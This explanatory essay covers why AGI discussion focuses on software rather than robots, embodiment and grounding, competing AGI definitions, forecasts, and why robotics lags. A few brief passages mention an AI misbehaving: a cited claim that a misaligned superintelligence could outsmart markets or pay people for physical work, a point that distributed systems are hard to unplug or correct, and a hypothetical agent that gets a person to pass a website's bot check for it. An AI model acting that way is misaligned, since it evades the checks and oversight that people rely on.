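# Why AGI debates centre on software rather than robots, and whether intelligence needs a body

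## What do AGI, robots and embodiment mean in this debate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, whereas a chess program or a spam filter handles only one. Definitions differ on whether those tasks include physical ones, such as cooking a meal or mending a pipe. Most discussion of AGI is about software that runs in data centres and that people use through a screen. Critics of that focus point out that every general intelligence we know of developed in a body, and they expect a machine without one to lack something essential. How much the two sides really disagree depends a good deal on what they mean by "robot", "embodiment" and "grounding".

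### A robot is a body plus a controller

ISO (2021), the international standards organisation, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions things. "Actuated" means driven by motors or similar parts. ISO adds in a note that a robot includes its control system. The draft of the next edition has the same definition and note.

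In a modern robot the control system is largely software. Many times a second it reads sensor data (camera images, joint angles, the force on a gripper), computes what to do next and sends commands to the motors. AI and robotics therefore overlap, because a capable robot needs a capable controller, and that controller can be an AI that runs in a data centre and sends its commands over a network. But many robots contain little AI. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research overview from Meta, does not count robots and drones as AI agents if a person steers them remotely or they follow a fixed program.

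### What a language model is

Most AGI talk centres on one kind of software, the language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. It is first trained on an enormous body of text. The training program hides the next word of a passage, or a word in the middle, and the network assigns a probability to each candidate. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to make the word the writer actually used more likely. After this, people usually rate the model's answers, and developers train it to favour the ones people prefer. Developers often also train it by trial and error on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as coding tasks.

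A text-only model takes in text and puts out text. Multimodal models also process images and audio. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a further extension, the vision-language-action model, which trains on text and images and also learns to control a body. Language models therefore already overlap with robotics.

How large language models learn matters for any comparison with children or animals. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on neuroscience and AI, points out that people and animals learn on many timescales, from seconds to years, while a large language model has only two. The first is pretraining, which is long and expensive, and the second is use, which is fast. What a user types can shape the answers for the rest of the conversation, but the model's weights do not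 change unless developers train it again.

### Embodiment comes in degrees

Fellous and colleagues call a system embodied if it is "autonomous and situated in feedback with an environment". Its sensors take in information, its actuators change the environment, and that change affects what the sensors pick up next. This feedback loop can be more or less physical.

A robot in a kitchen is embodied in the full sense. If it pushes a glass too hard, its camera and force sensor both register the glass sliding. It has to cope with friction, wear and the delay between sensing and acting, whether or not its designers anticipated them.

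In virtual embodiment, a simulated body senses and acts in a physics simulation instead of the physical world. Fung and colleagues describe Meta Motivo, a Meta model that controls a simulated humanoid figure. A user gives it a pose to reach or a motion to track, and the model has to move the whole body to match. The figure can lose its balance and fall, but it can only encounter the kinds of surprise that the simulation contains.

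The software agent comes further down. It acts on a computer and sees the results, for example by running code, reading the error message and trying again. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) imagine a language model on a server that browses the internet, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes, compare which line of work pays best, and ask a cooperative person to get it past a website's bot check. It has no limbs or location that matter to the task, but it can act and observe the effects of its actions.

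The lowest rung is a system that only receives recorded data. Even if it trained on every cooking video ever made, it would see only the results of other people's actions. Its outputs don't affect the data it receives next. Language models are in roughly this position during pretraining, but many are later used as software agents, so the same model can occupy different rungs at different stages.

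Researchers disagree about where on this scale embodiment starts. Ma and Narayanan define it as spatial presence in the physical world and call everything else digital, although they also use "virtual embodiment" for agents in physics simulations. Fellous and colleagues explicitly include simulated systems. Fung and colleagues include anything with a visual, virtual or physical form, such as an assistant in smart glasses, but exclude agents that exist only on the web without a visual form. By this definition, an animated face brings a chatbot closer to embodiment, but a web agent without a visual form doesn't count even if it is far more active.

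The claim that "intelligence needs a body" requires different things under these definitions. Under the narrow definition, it requires robots. Under the definition of Fellous and colleagues, a simulated figure that learns to walk and stack blocks would meet the requirement, and the whole simulation could run in the same data centre as a language model.

### Grounding, and the word "cup"

Grounding is a link between a system's symbols and the things they stand for, by whatever route the link comes about. Ma and Narayanan require that the link be consistent and causal, and that it lead to something outside the symbols themselves. (In his 2023 paper Chalmers warns that philosophers use the same word for something else, the way that less fundamental facts rest on more fundamental ones. AI researchers mean roughly that the senses and the environment cause the processing.)

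A system can have some grounding for a word without having a body. A robot that fetches cups on request has both, because "cup" picks out the thing its camera finds and its gripper closes on. An image model trained on millions of captioned photographs has no body, but its word "cup" is reliably tied to how cups look. For a software agent that manages stock for an online shop, the word is tied to a count that goes up by twelve when the agent orders twelve cups and down by one when a customer buys one.

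A factory arm that presses lids onto cups and stops when a force sensor detects resistance has a body, acts, and senses the result. But it has no symbol for a cup, so it has nothing to ground. Ma and Narayanan say that embodiment brings grounding with it, which seems right only for systems that use symbols.

The dispute is about models that have learned words like "cup" only from text. Such a model can state that cups hold tea and break when they fall on stone, but people disagree about whether its word "cup" is linked to actual cups or only to other words. This is a modern form of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that language itself can provide the link. His example is the name "Obama". Obama caused people to use the name, and their use of it reaches the reader, so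 a system with no senses beyond text input could still think about him. In the same way, the word "cup" would be linked to cups through the people who drank from them and wrote about it. Chalmers accepts that such a system would only partly grasp sensory concepts like redness and concepts of bodily action like walking or dancing. On his view, then, it could refer to cups without fully grasping what it is to lift one.

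### The two claims

The software-first claim is that advanced AI matters for what it can work out and set in motion, and that a body is optional. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" of this kind. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has every interface available to a person working remotely. It has no physical body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer. He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

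People who worry about AI risk made the same point earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection" to cause trouble, since it could outsmart markets or pay people to do its physical work. A forum post, *A rant against robots*, argues that picturing AI as a robot is misleading because people can imagine unplugging a robot, or listening to what it says and correcting it in time. Both are hard to do with a recommendation system that runs across many data centres and issues millions of suggestions a minute. The post also dismisses robots because self-driving cars were not yet on the market. That argument is now out of date, and Amodei lists self-driving cars among the machines that an AI could take over.

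Fellous and colleagues make the embodiment claim explicitly, hypothesising that "embodiment is necessary (but not necessarily sufficient) to create generally intelligent agents". They observe that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. They also treat intelligence broadly, as the adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. In this sense, octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees show intelligence without human language, and their abilities are evolutionarily continuous with ours. They suggest that language models may already show *simulated* general intelligence, but that actual general intelligence may require a body.

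*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which physical limits, the demands of staying alive and the coupling of sensing to movement are part of what intelligence is. But it concedes that the evidence does not rule out general intelligence in a disembodied system. Ma and Narayanan object to the argument from known examples because all the examples are organisms, so they cannot show which features of organisms are responsible for intelligence. The argument is still a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, since nobody has an uncontested example of general intelligence without a body.

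### Three questions that people run together

Put side by side, the two claims sound like a contradiction. Mostly they are answers to different questions.

Whether "AGI" includes physical skill is a question of definition, so no experiment will settle it. For example, a system might prove theorems and run a company's accounts but be unable to load a dishwasher. Whether it counts as AGI depends on what the person using the term wants it for. Someone forecasting the future of office work may reasonably choose a different definition from someone forecasting the future of all work.

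Whether a mind needs a body to develop is a factual question, and the answer may differ between humans and machines. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses, including bodily ones, would never learn to think. He sees no similar obstacle for an artificial system, which need not acquire its abilities the way an infant does. People can also confuse needing a body with benefiting from one. Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence requires a body, yet they expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise *first* from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital environment is so hard to build. A commenter under *A rant against robots* similarly argues that an intelligence can do without a body, but that its designers then have to build in much of what a baby picks up by learning to control its limbs.

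The question of impact is whether an AI needs a body to have a large effect. Amodei answers that people already get a great deal done through others they have never met in person, and that an AI could also speed up robotics research or have robots built. He concedes that the physical world's response time may limit such a system. Someone could accept all his premises about intelligence and still expect a smaller effect, if they think that most of what matters in an economy is digging, building and caring for people.

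Someone can answer yes to one of these questions without answering yes to the others. A person who insists that AGI must be able to cook can still think that a system that can't cook could upend science or politics. Recommendation algorithms are an existing example. They have no body and nobody calls them AGI, yet *A rant against robots* ranks YouTube's among the most influential opinion-makers in the world. Conversely, someone can define AGI purely by desk work and believe that only a system that has had a body will ever do all of that work well.

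One can also hold that a body is essential for developing AGI but irrelevant to its impact. Engineers could train a system in a robot or a simulator and then copy its weights to thousands of servers, where no copy would have a body. Chalmers argues against the view that thinking requires senses, but he words that view to allow for such a case. On his wording, thinking requires *having had* the capacity to sense, so a being that later lost its senses could go on thinking with what they had given it.

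## Why do most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill?

The practice of judging a machine's intelligence without giving it a body is older than the term AGI. It goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, although he first considered a machine with a body.

### Turing's two reasons

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery. The result would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, as well as an electronic brain. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, because it could roam the countryside and find things out for itself, but he also thought it far too slow and impractical. With 1948 technology the machine would be enormous, even if the brain stayed in one place and controlled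 the body from a distance. It would endanger the people it met, and it would still have no experience of food, sex or sport.

So he proposed to start with a brain that had little or no body, and suggested tasks that would suit it: games such as chess and poker, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning a language would be the most impressive of these, but he suspected that it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. That guess now looks wrong, since machines without bodies have made the most progress in language. He left out the body for reasons of cost and safety. He did not claim that bodies have nothing to do with thinking, and he came close to the opposite view when he called the robot the sure way to build a thinking machine.

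Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. In its usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing chose typing to keep the players' bodies out of the test, and he saw an advantage in drawing "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Even if chemists could make perfect artificial skin, he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in it. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may brag about their strength, but the interrogator can't demand a practical demonstration.

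This fairness argument is stronger for excluding looks than for excluding physical skill. Nobody takes skin texture as a sign of intelligence, but tying a knot may involve intelligence, and the ban on demonstrations excludes both.

Turing also thought that people could educate a machine without a body. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. Such a machine would have no legs, so nobody could send it out to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes either. This did not worry him, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, got an education once she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. (Keller could touch and move, which his machine could not.)

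Turing's 1950 paper is less one-sided than its reputation. When he estimated how much memory a machine would need to play the imitation game well, he added "at any rate against a blind man". He seems to have expected an interrogator who could see to ask harder questions, even if they were typed. He ended the paper by suggesting that researchers could start with an abstract activity like chess, or could buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English the way people teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

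### How "cognitive" entered the definition

People now define AGI by its benchmark results, its inner workings, its economic impact or what IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls "vibes". The best-known attempt to sort out these definitions, Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), compares nine of them.

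The term AGI has been traced to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. He described an AI that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Many industrial phases involve physical work such as lifting, and Gubrud's wording leaves open whether the AGI would do that work or only the thinking.

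The narrower meaning came from Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001. Morris and colleagues report that they used it for a machine able to do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". Because this definition covers only cognitive tasks, a system can qualify without a robot body. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also co-wrote "Levels of AGI", which helps explain why the two definitions are similar.

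OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, but "most" allows a system to qualify even if it can't do much of it. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI had robots in mind, because it shut down its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since the closure came three years after the charter and may reflect OpenAI's spending priorities more than what it meant by AGI.

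Morris and colleagues derive six principles for a good definition from their comparison. The third is that a definition should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. (Metacognitive abilities include learning a new task and knowing when to ask for help.) Physical ability makes a system more general, they say, but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite to achieving AGI". They observe that most definitions already focus on non-physical tasks and that the physical abilities of AI systems seem to lag behind the rest. They also accept that a system may need a body to learn some of what it has to know about the world, which would make a body critical to some paths to AGI even if the definition didn't require one.

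Neither observation is a strong argument for leaving out physical skill. The first is about how people use the word. The second explains why someone who wants a near-term milestone would leave robots out, but a skill can lag behind others and still be part of general intelligence.

"Levels of AGI" also leaves physical skill out of its rating scheme. The scheme compares a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill, and a general system has to reach a given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent AGI" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, and "Expert" at least the 90th.

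### Ten abilities and a missing one

The term "cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which tasks to test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in mental work as a well-educated adult, and it takes its list of abilities from psychology.

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over decades by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at another, the two probably draw on a common ability. The theory has dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top.

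Hendrycks and colleagues turn this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score":

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. These results are from October 2025, and developers have released stronger models since.

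The theory contains more than ten broad abilities. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) puts the number at about sixteen. Hendrycks and colleagues omit some that psychologists list, including touch, smell, the sense of where one's limbs are, and the skill and speed of movement. They say they left out motor skill and touch because they want to measure what a mind can do, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

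"A Definition of AGI" does not restrict its test to purely mental abilities. Two senses, sight and hearing, make up a fifth of the score. Three of the ten points for hearing are for the quality and responsiveness of the system's synthesised voice, which is about as close to an actuator as software gets. The speed tests include how quickly and accurately the system moves a virtual mouse pointer. In one visual puzzle, the system has to pick the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, so the test also includes some reasoning about bodily action. A person could demonstrate all ten abilities on a video call, and that seems to describe the boundary better than "mind" does.

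Leaving out physical skill has a fairly small effect on GPT-5's score. If the test had an eleventh, equally weighted part for physical skill and GPT-5 scored zero on it, its total would fall from 57% to about 52%. Changing the weights of the existing parts can change the total by at least as much. Reynolds objects to equal weights because a slow system can still learn, whereas a system that stores nothing can't build on its experience. Under his illustrative weights, which are based partly on how closely each human ability tracks the general factor, GPT-5 scores about 64%. Physical skill matters more at the top of the scale. A system that was perfect at everything else would count as AGI on the existing test, but would score only 91% with the eleventh part.

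### Definitions that keep the body

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, argued that Turing's test left out too much of what people can do. He proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a machine must do everything that people can do in the world of objects and other people, so well that people can't tell it from a person. The candidate therefore has to be a robot that can find, sort and handle things, and also talk about them.

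Harnad added physical tasks to Turing's test because he thought that people's words depend on their dealings with the things the words are about. He therefore suspected that only a machine able to pass the robotic test could pass the typed one. If he is right, designers have to build the robot's abilities even into a machine that will only be tested by typing. Language models are some evidence against this. Morris and colleagues say that they already pass some versions of the typed test, and they have never handled anything. A defender of Harnad can reply that he had in mind a pen pal of many years, and that five minutes of chat is a much weaker test.

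Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a more everyday test in 2010. A machine must enter a house it has never seen, find the coffee, water, a mug and the coffee maker, and make a cup of coffee. Most adults can do this without much thought, but it is hard for a machine because every kitchen is different and nobody has told it where anything is.

In 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The others were understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Three years later he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which doesn't include the cooking test. He can hold both standards if he uses them for different purposes, but readers of his claims about AGI have to check which one he means.

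The broadest wording comes from surveys. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would accomplish *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, that includes physical work such as cooking and plumbing. The median answer gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026).

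The same researchers gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that occupations are bundles of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Some respondents may have expected people to keep employing humans in certain jobs, such as the priesthood, whatever machines could do, but that hardly explains the 69-year gap between the two forecasts. The wording of a question can evidently change the forecast date greatly, even when both versions include physical work.

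### What a robot criterion does to a forecast

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus come closest to comparing definitions of general AI with and without physical skill. One is about the first "general" AI system, which must have robotic skill, and the other is about the first "weakly general" system, which has no robot task. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the first question on another forecasting site, sets out the robotic criterion. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, on its own, given suitable actuators and human-readable instructions. A single demonstration is enough.

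In October 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. The two questions differ in every other criterion as well as the robotic one, so the gap of three years and two months can't be read as the time that robots need to catch up. The table takes the weakly general criteria from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier title of the weakly general question.

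| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; 75th percentile on a school mathematics exam | 90% on average across a large set of subject exams, and at least 75% in each |
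| Other software skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Robotics | None | Assemble the model car |

Forecasters give one date for the whole list, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the model car and how much from, for example, the stricter conversation test. The forecasts also change a lot while the definition stays the same. According to 80,000 Hours, the median for the general system was 2033 in February 2026. It then moved forward by more than two years in eight months, a shift equal to most of the gap between the two questions.

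80,000 Hours considers the general question too strict because robotics lags, so an AI might do remote jobs or help with research well before it could build the car. It also considers the question too lax because none of the criteria involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Leaving physical work out of the definition does not guarantee an early forecast. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. That is twenty years later than the Metaculus date for a system that can build a model car. The forecasters are different people, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those on Metaculus are unusually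 interested in AI. But the 2026 definition also sets a far higher bar for desk work, which can easily outweigh the lack of a physical requirement.

### One system, four verdicts

Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several kinds of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported it. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but anyone can repeat the exercise with a hypothetical system.

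Suppose a company has an AI that does every kind of desk work better than nine out of ten specialists. It writes software, drafts contracts, plans experiments and learns new desk jobs as they appear. Its engineers connect it to a good robot arm with cameras and tell it to load a dishwasher. It can describe exactly where each plate should go, but it drops the plates when it tries to put them there.

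| Definition | What decides the case | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | It reaches the 90th percentile on non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | Yes, at the "Expert" level |
| OpenAI's charter | Whether desk work makes up most economically valuable work | Unclear |
| Metaculus, first general system | It would have to assemble the model car | Almost certainly not |
| "Every task", as in the researchers' survey | Loading a dishwasher is a task | No |

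Unlike the other verdicts, the OpenAI verdict depends on the share of work that needs no body, and that share depends on whether one counts wages, hours or types of job. The verdict can also change while the system stays the same. If the AI's success at desk work made that work very cheap, desk work might shrink as a share of economic value, and most of the remaining valuable work could be physical. The system would then be further from meeting OpenAI's definition.

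### Does leaving out the body make the goal easier by fiat?

Leaving physical skill out of a definition of AGI can only bring the date of AGI forward or leave it unchanged. Any system that meets a definition with a physical test also meets the same definition without it, but a system could meet the shorter definition and still fail the physical test.

The early history doesn't fit the suspicion, implied by "by fiat", that people excluded physical skill to match what machines were about to achieve. When Turing separated intellectual from physical ability in 1950, machines could do little of either, and two years earlier he had thought that learning a language might be impossible without a body. Legg and Goertzel chose "cognitive tasks" long before anyone had a capable language model. *A Definition of AGI* doesn't fit the suspicion very well either, since GPT-5 fell 43 points short on its tests,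 none of which were physical.

The suspicion has more force against "Levels of AGI". The paper mentions the slow progress of robotics while arguing that robotics should not count, and Morris and colleagues, who wrote it, work for a company with a stake in what counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones makes the general point that such a stake doesn't make a definition false but does make it less independent as a public standard. The paper also defines "cognitive" as non-physical, which excludes physical skill from cognition regardless of what the brain does when someone threads a needle.

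Leaving out physical skill does the most harm when people forget that it was left out. A company could announce AGI based on a system that can do only desk work, and commentators could then discuss what happens now that machines can do every job. Both might be using the term correctly by some definition, but the system's success at desk work wouldn't show that machines can do every job.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill on the grounds that it measures equipment rather than mind. This is clearly right in some cases. A pianist who breaks both wrists can't play, but she still knows the music and is no less intelligent. Similarly, a language model isn't less intelligent because its developers didn't give it an arm.

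Physical skill also depends on what the brain has learned. Two pianists with equally healthy hands can differ enormously in how well they play, mostly because of that learning. Similarly, a robot that drops plates may have a good enough arm but poor control. If a person can load the dishwasher by steering the same arm remotely, using only the pictures from its cameras, then the arm is good enough and the AI lacks control. Control here means judging how hard to grip, detecting that a plate is slipping and correcting the grip in time. This is all information processing, which these definitions otherwise count as mental.

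The argument about equipment justifies leaving out strength, reach and the number of fingers, but not control. The Metaculus criterion is better in this respect because it gives the system "appropriate actuators" and tests what it can do with them. Its weak point is the word "appropriate". If the best robot hand on the market can't feel a small screw, the hand may be the reason the assembly fails. The obvious check would be to have a human operator try the task with the same hand.

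Someone who forecasts only office work can still leave out control of a body, because the forecast doesn't cover physical tasks. That reason doesn't depend on whether such control belongs to the mind or to the equipment.

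## Why did software advance faster than robots?

Picking up a plate is easier for most people than proving a new theorem, but for machines it has often been harder. The best-known explanation is about evolution, and the others are about where machines get their data and how easily they can practise.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill in perception and movement. For example, getting a chess-playing robot to choose moves that beat a grandmaster is now an easier engineering problem than getting it to pick up a bishop without knocking over the pawns.

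Moravec thought evolution explained why software advanced faster than robots. Natural selection has been refining animals' ability to sense and move for hundreds of millions of years. People see and grasp objects so well, and with so little awareness of how they do it, that these tasks seem simple. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, people are bad at mathematics even though it isn't especially hard in itself, so a machine can overtake them without being very good at it.

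Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers seldom discuss either kind because there is little to gain from working on them. If they look only at the remaining tasks, it will seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

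This is a good argument against treating the paradox as a general law, though a weaker one against what Moravec observed. A biased choice of examples can produce a false correlation, but it can't explain why the robots of 1988 had such trouble crossing a room.

Progress since 1988 is a better test of the evolutionary explanation. If older skills are harder to copy, vision and walking should have been among the last skills that machines acquired. Yet machine vision improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began to train large neural networks on graphics chips. According to Arvind Narayanan, most of the scientific ideas already existed when Moravec published his book. Walking has improved a lot too. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots that learn in simulation, describes four-legged robots that learned to cross difficult ground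 and drones that beat human racing champions. Skilled hands evolved much more recently than eyes or legs, but robots still have more trouble handling objects than walking.

Reasoning doesn't fully fit Moravec's argument either. He had in mind programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in a small world with fixed rules. These programs failed outside such worlds because everyday reasoning depends on a lot of common sense. Language is also a recent human ability, but machines became fluent in it decades after they learned to play checkers.

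Moravec's paradox is best read as describing a period when programmers wrote most of the rules by hand. People can state the rules of chess but not how they catch a slipping cup, and evolution may well be the reason. Once machines could learn from examples or practice, nobody had to state the rules. Progress then depended on how plentiful the examples were and how easily machines could practise. Arvind Narayanan warns that the paradox offers "false comfort" about robots, since a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in computer vision.

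### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learn from trillions of words that people wrote for other reasons, such as selling a car or winning an argument. People leave no comparable record of how they move their hands. A robot learning to fold a towel needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and until recently hardly anyone had a reason to record them together.

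Such recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task repeatedly while a computer logs the camera images and joint movements. Each recording takes at least as long as the task, and the operator needs skill and patience.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, put a number on the difference. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time held about one year of robot activity. He cites a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence for the conversion and doesn't spell out the steps, but round figures give a similar answer for text alone:

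1. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process.
2. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 11.25 trillion words.
3. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 45 billion minutes.
4. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the reading would take about 86,000 years without a break.

The estimate becomes 257,000 years if the reader reads for eight hours a day, and falls to 29,000 if the reader takes no breaks and has only a third of the text to read. It is therefore accurate only to within a factor of a few, as "on the order of" implies.

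Goldberg adds that at the current rate a robot dataset of this size would take 100,000 years to collect. The figure shows how large the gap is, but it is a poor forecast because the rate can grow. If collectors recorded one year of data in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year. A fleet of 100,000 robots, each recording for eight hours a day, would collect that much in three years, although teleoperation would also require 100,000 people.

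It is also unclear how much of the 100,000-year data gap between language models and robots has to be closed. An hour of reading covers 15,000 words on any number of subjects, whereas an hour of towel folding may contain thirty nearly identical towels, which makes the gap look even worse. But a robot whose controller starts from a model trained on web data doesn't have to learn what a towel is from teleoperation, and children learn to handle cups within a few years.

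The variety of training data matters as much as the quantity. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is over twenty times as much as the largest teleoperated dataset he cites, but a robot can't learn to cook from data about sorting packages.

People who expect the gap to close quickly usually point to simulation or to videos of people. Simulation can supply the hours, since 10,000 simulated robots running at ten times normal speed would get through 100,000 years of practice in one year. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking, folding laundry or otherwise handling objects. But video is flat, so it doesn't give the exact position of each finger in three dimensions, and it contains no motor commands or direct measurements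 of force. Goldberg doesn't expect researchers to be able to recover precise movements from video in the foreseeable future.

He would rather put robots to work now, using conventional engineering wherever learning is not yet reliable, and let them collect data on the job. His examples are Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's sorting machines, both of which call on human operators when they get stuck. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but like the other side, he expects systems that learn everything from data to win in the end.

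### Practice is slow, and things break

A machine can also learn by trying things and keeping what works. In code and mathematics, a computer can run a test suite on thousands of attempted programs at once, or check a formal proof line by line, and a failed attempt uses only a little computing time.

Every attempt by a robot takes real time. Suppose a robot needs two minutes to try to hang a cup on a hook, including putting the cup back. A million attempts would keep it busy nonstop for almost four years. A hundred robots could finish in two weeks, but someone would have to buy them, repair them and pick up the cups they dropped, whereas a simulator puts every cup back with a single command.

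OpenAI ran into these problems when it trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Motors moved the hand's five fingers by pulling on artificial tendons. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that parts of the hand broke over time. The team enlarged a pulley in the wrist, which made its tendon last more than three times as long, and fitted better tensioners, which made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. They also limited the force of each motor manually, because their automatic methods were worse at preventing damage. The hand needed this work even though the team did the training in simulation and used the real hand mainly for testing. In a blog post about the result, Irpan (2019) called robot hardware "terrible to work with".

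Safety further limits how much robots can practise. A robot learning by trial and error has to try movements that may turn out to be bad, and a bad movement by a heavy arm can injure someone nearby, whereas faulty code on an isolated computer may only crash a program.

Then someone has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Even with a Rubik's Cube, which is either solved or not, Akkaya and colleagues found it hard to tell from camera images alone how far each face had turned. For part of the work, they used a commercial cube with built-in sensors, but it registered only quarter turns. They replaced its electronics with their own, and the readings were still off by about six degrees on average. Folding a shirt or cleaning a pan has no such definite end state, and a person often has to judge the result.

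Comparing two robots is also hard. Aljalbout and colleagues credit much of the progress in language and vision to large shared datasets that any laboratory can use to train and test its programs. A fixed set of photographs is enough for a program that labels pictures, but not for a robot, whose actions change what it sees next. Physical trials also never repeat exactly, so a laboratory may struggle to tell an improvement from luck.

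Some desk work is also hard to score. Arvind Narayanan suggests that AI may struggle to become as good at law as at chess because nothing can give instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. Difficulty in checking results is therefore only part of the reason robots fell behind. Another is that a program can draft a thousand legal arguments overnight without the physical wear that a robot's attempts cause.

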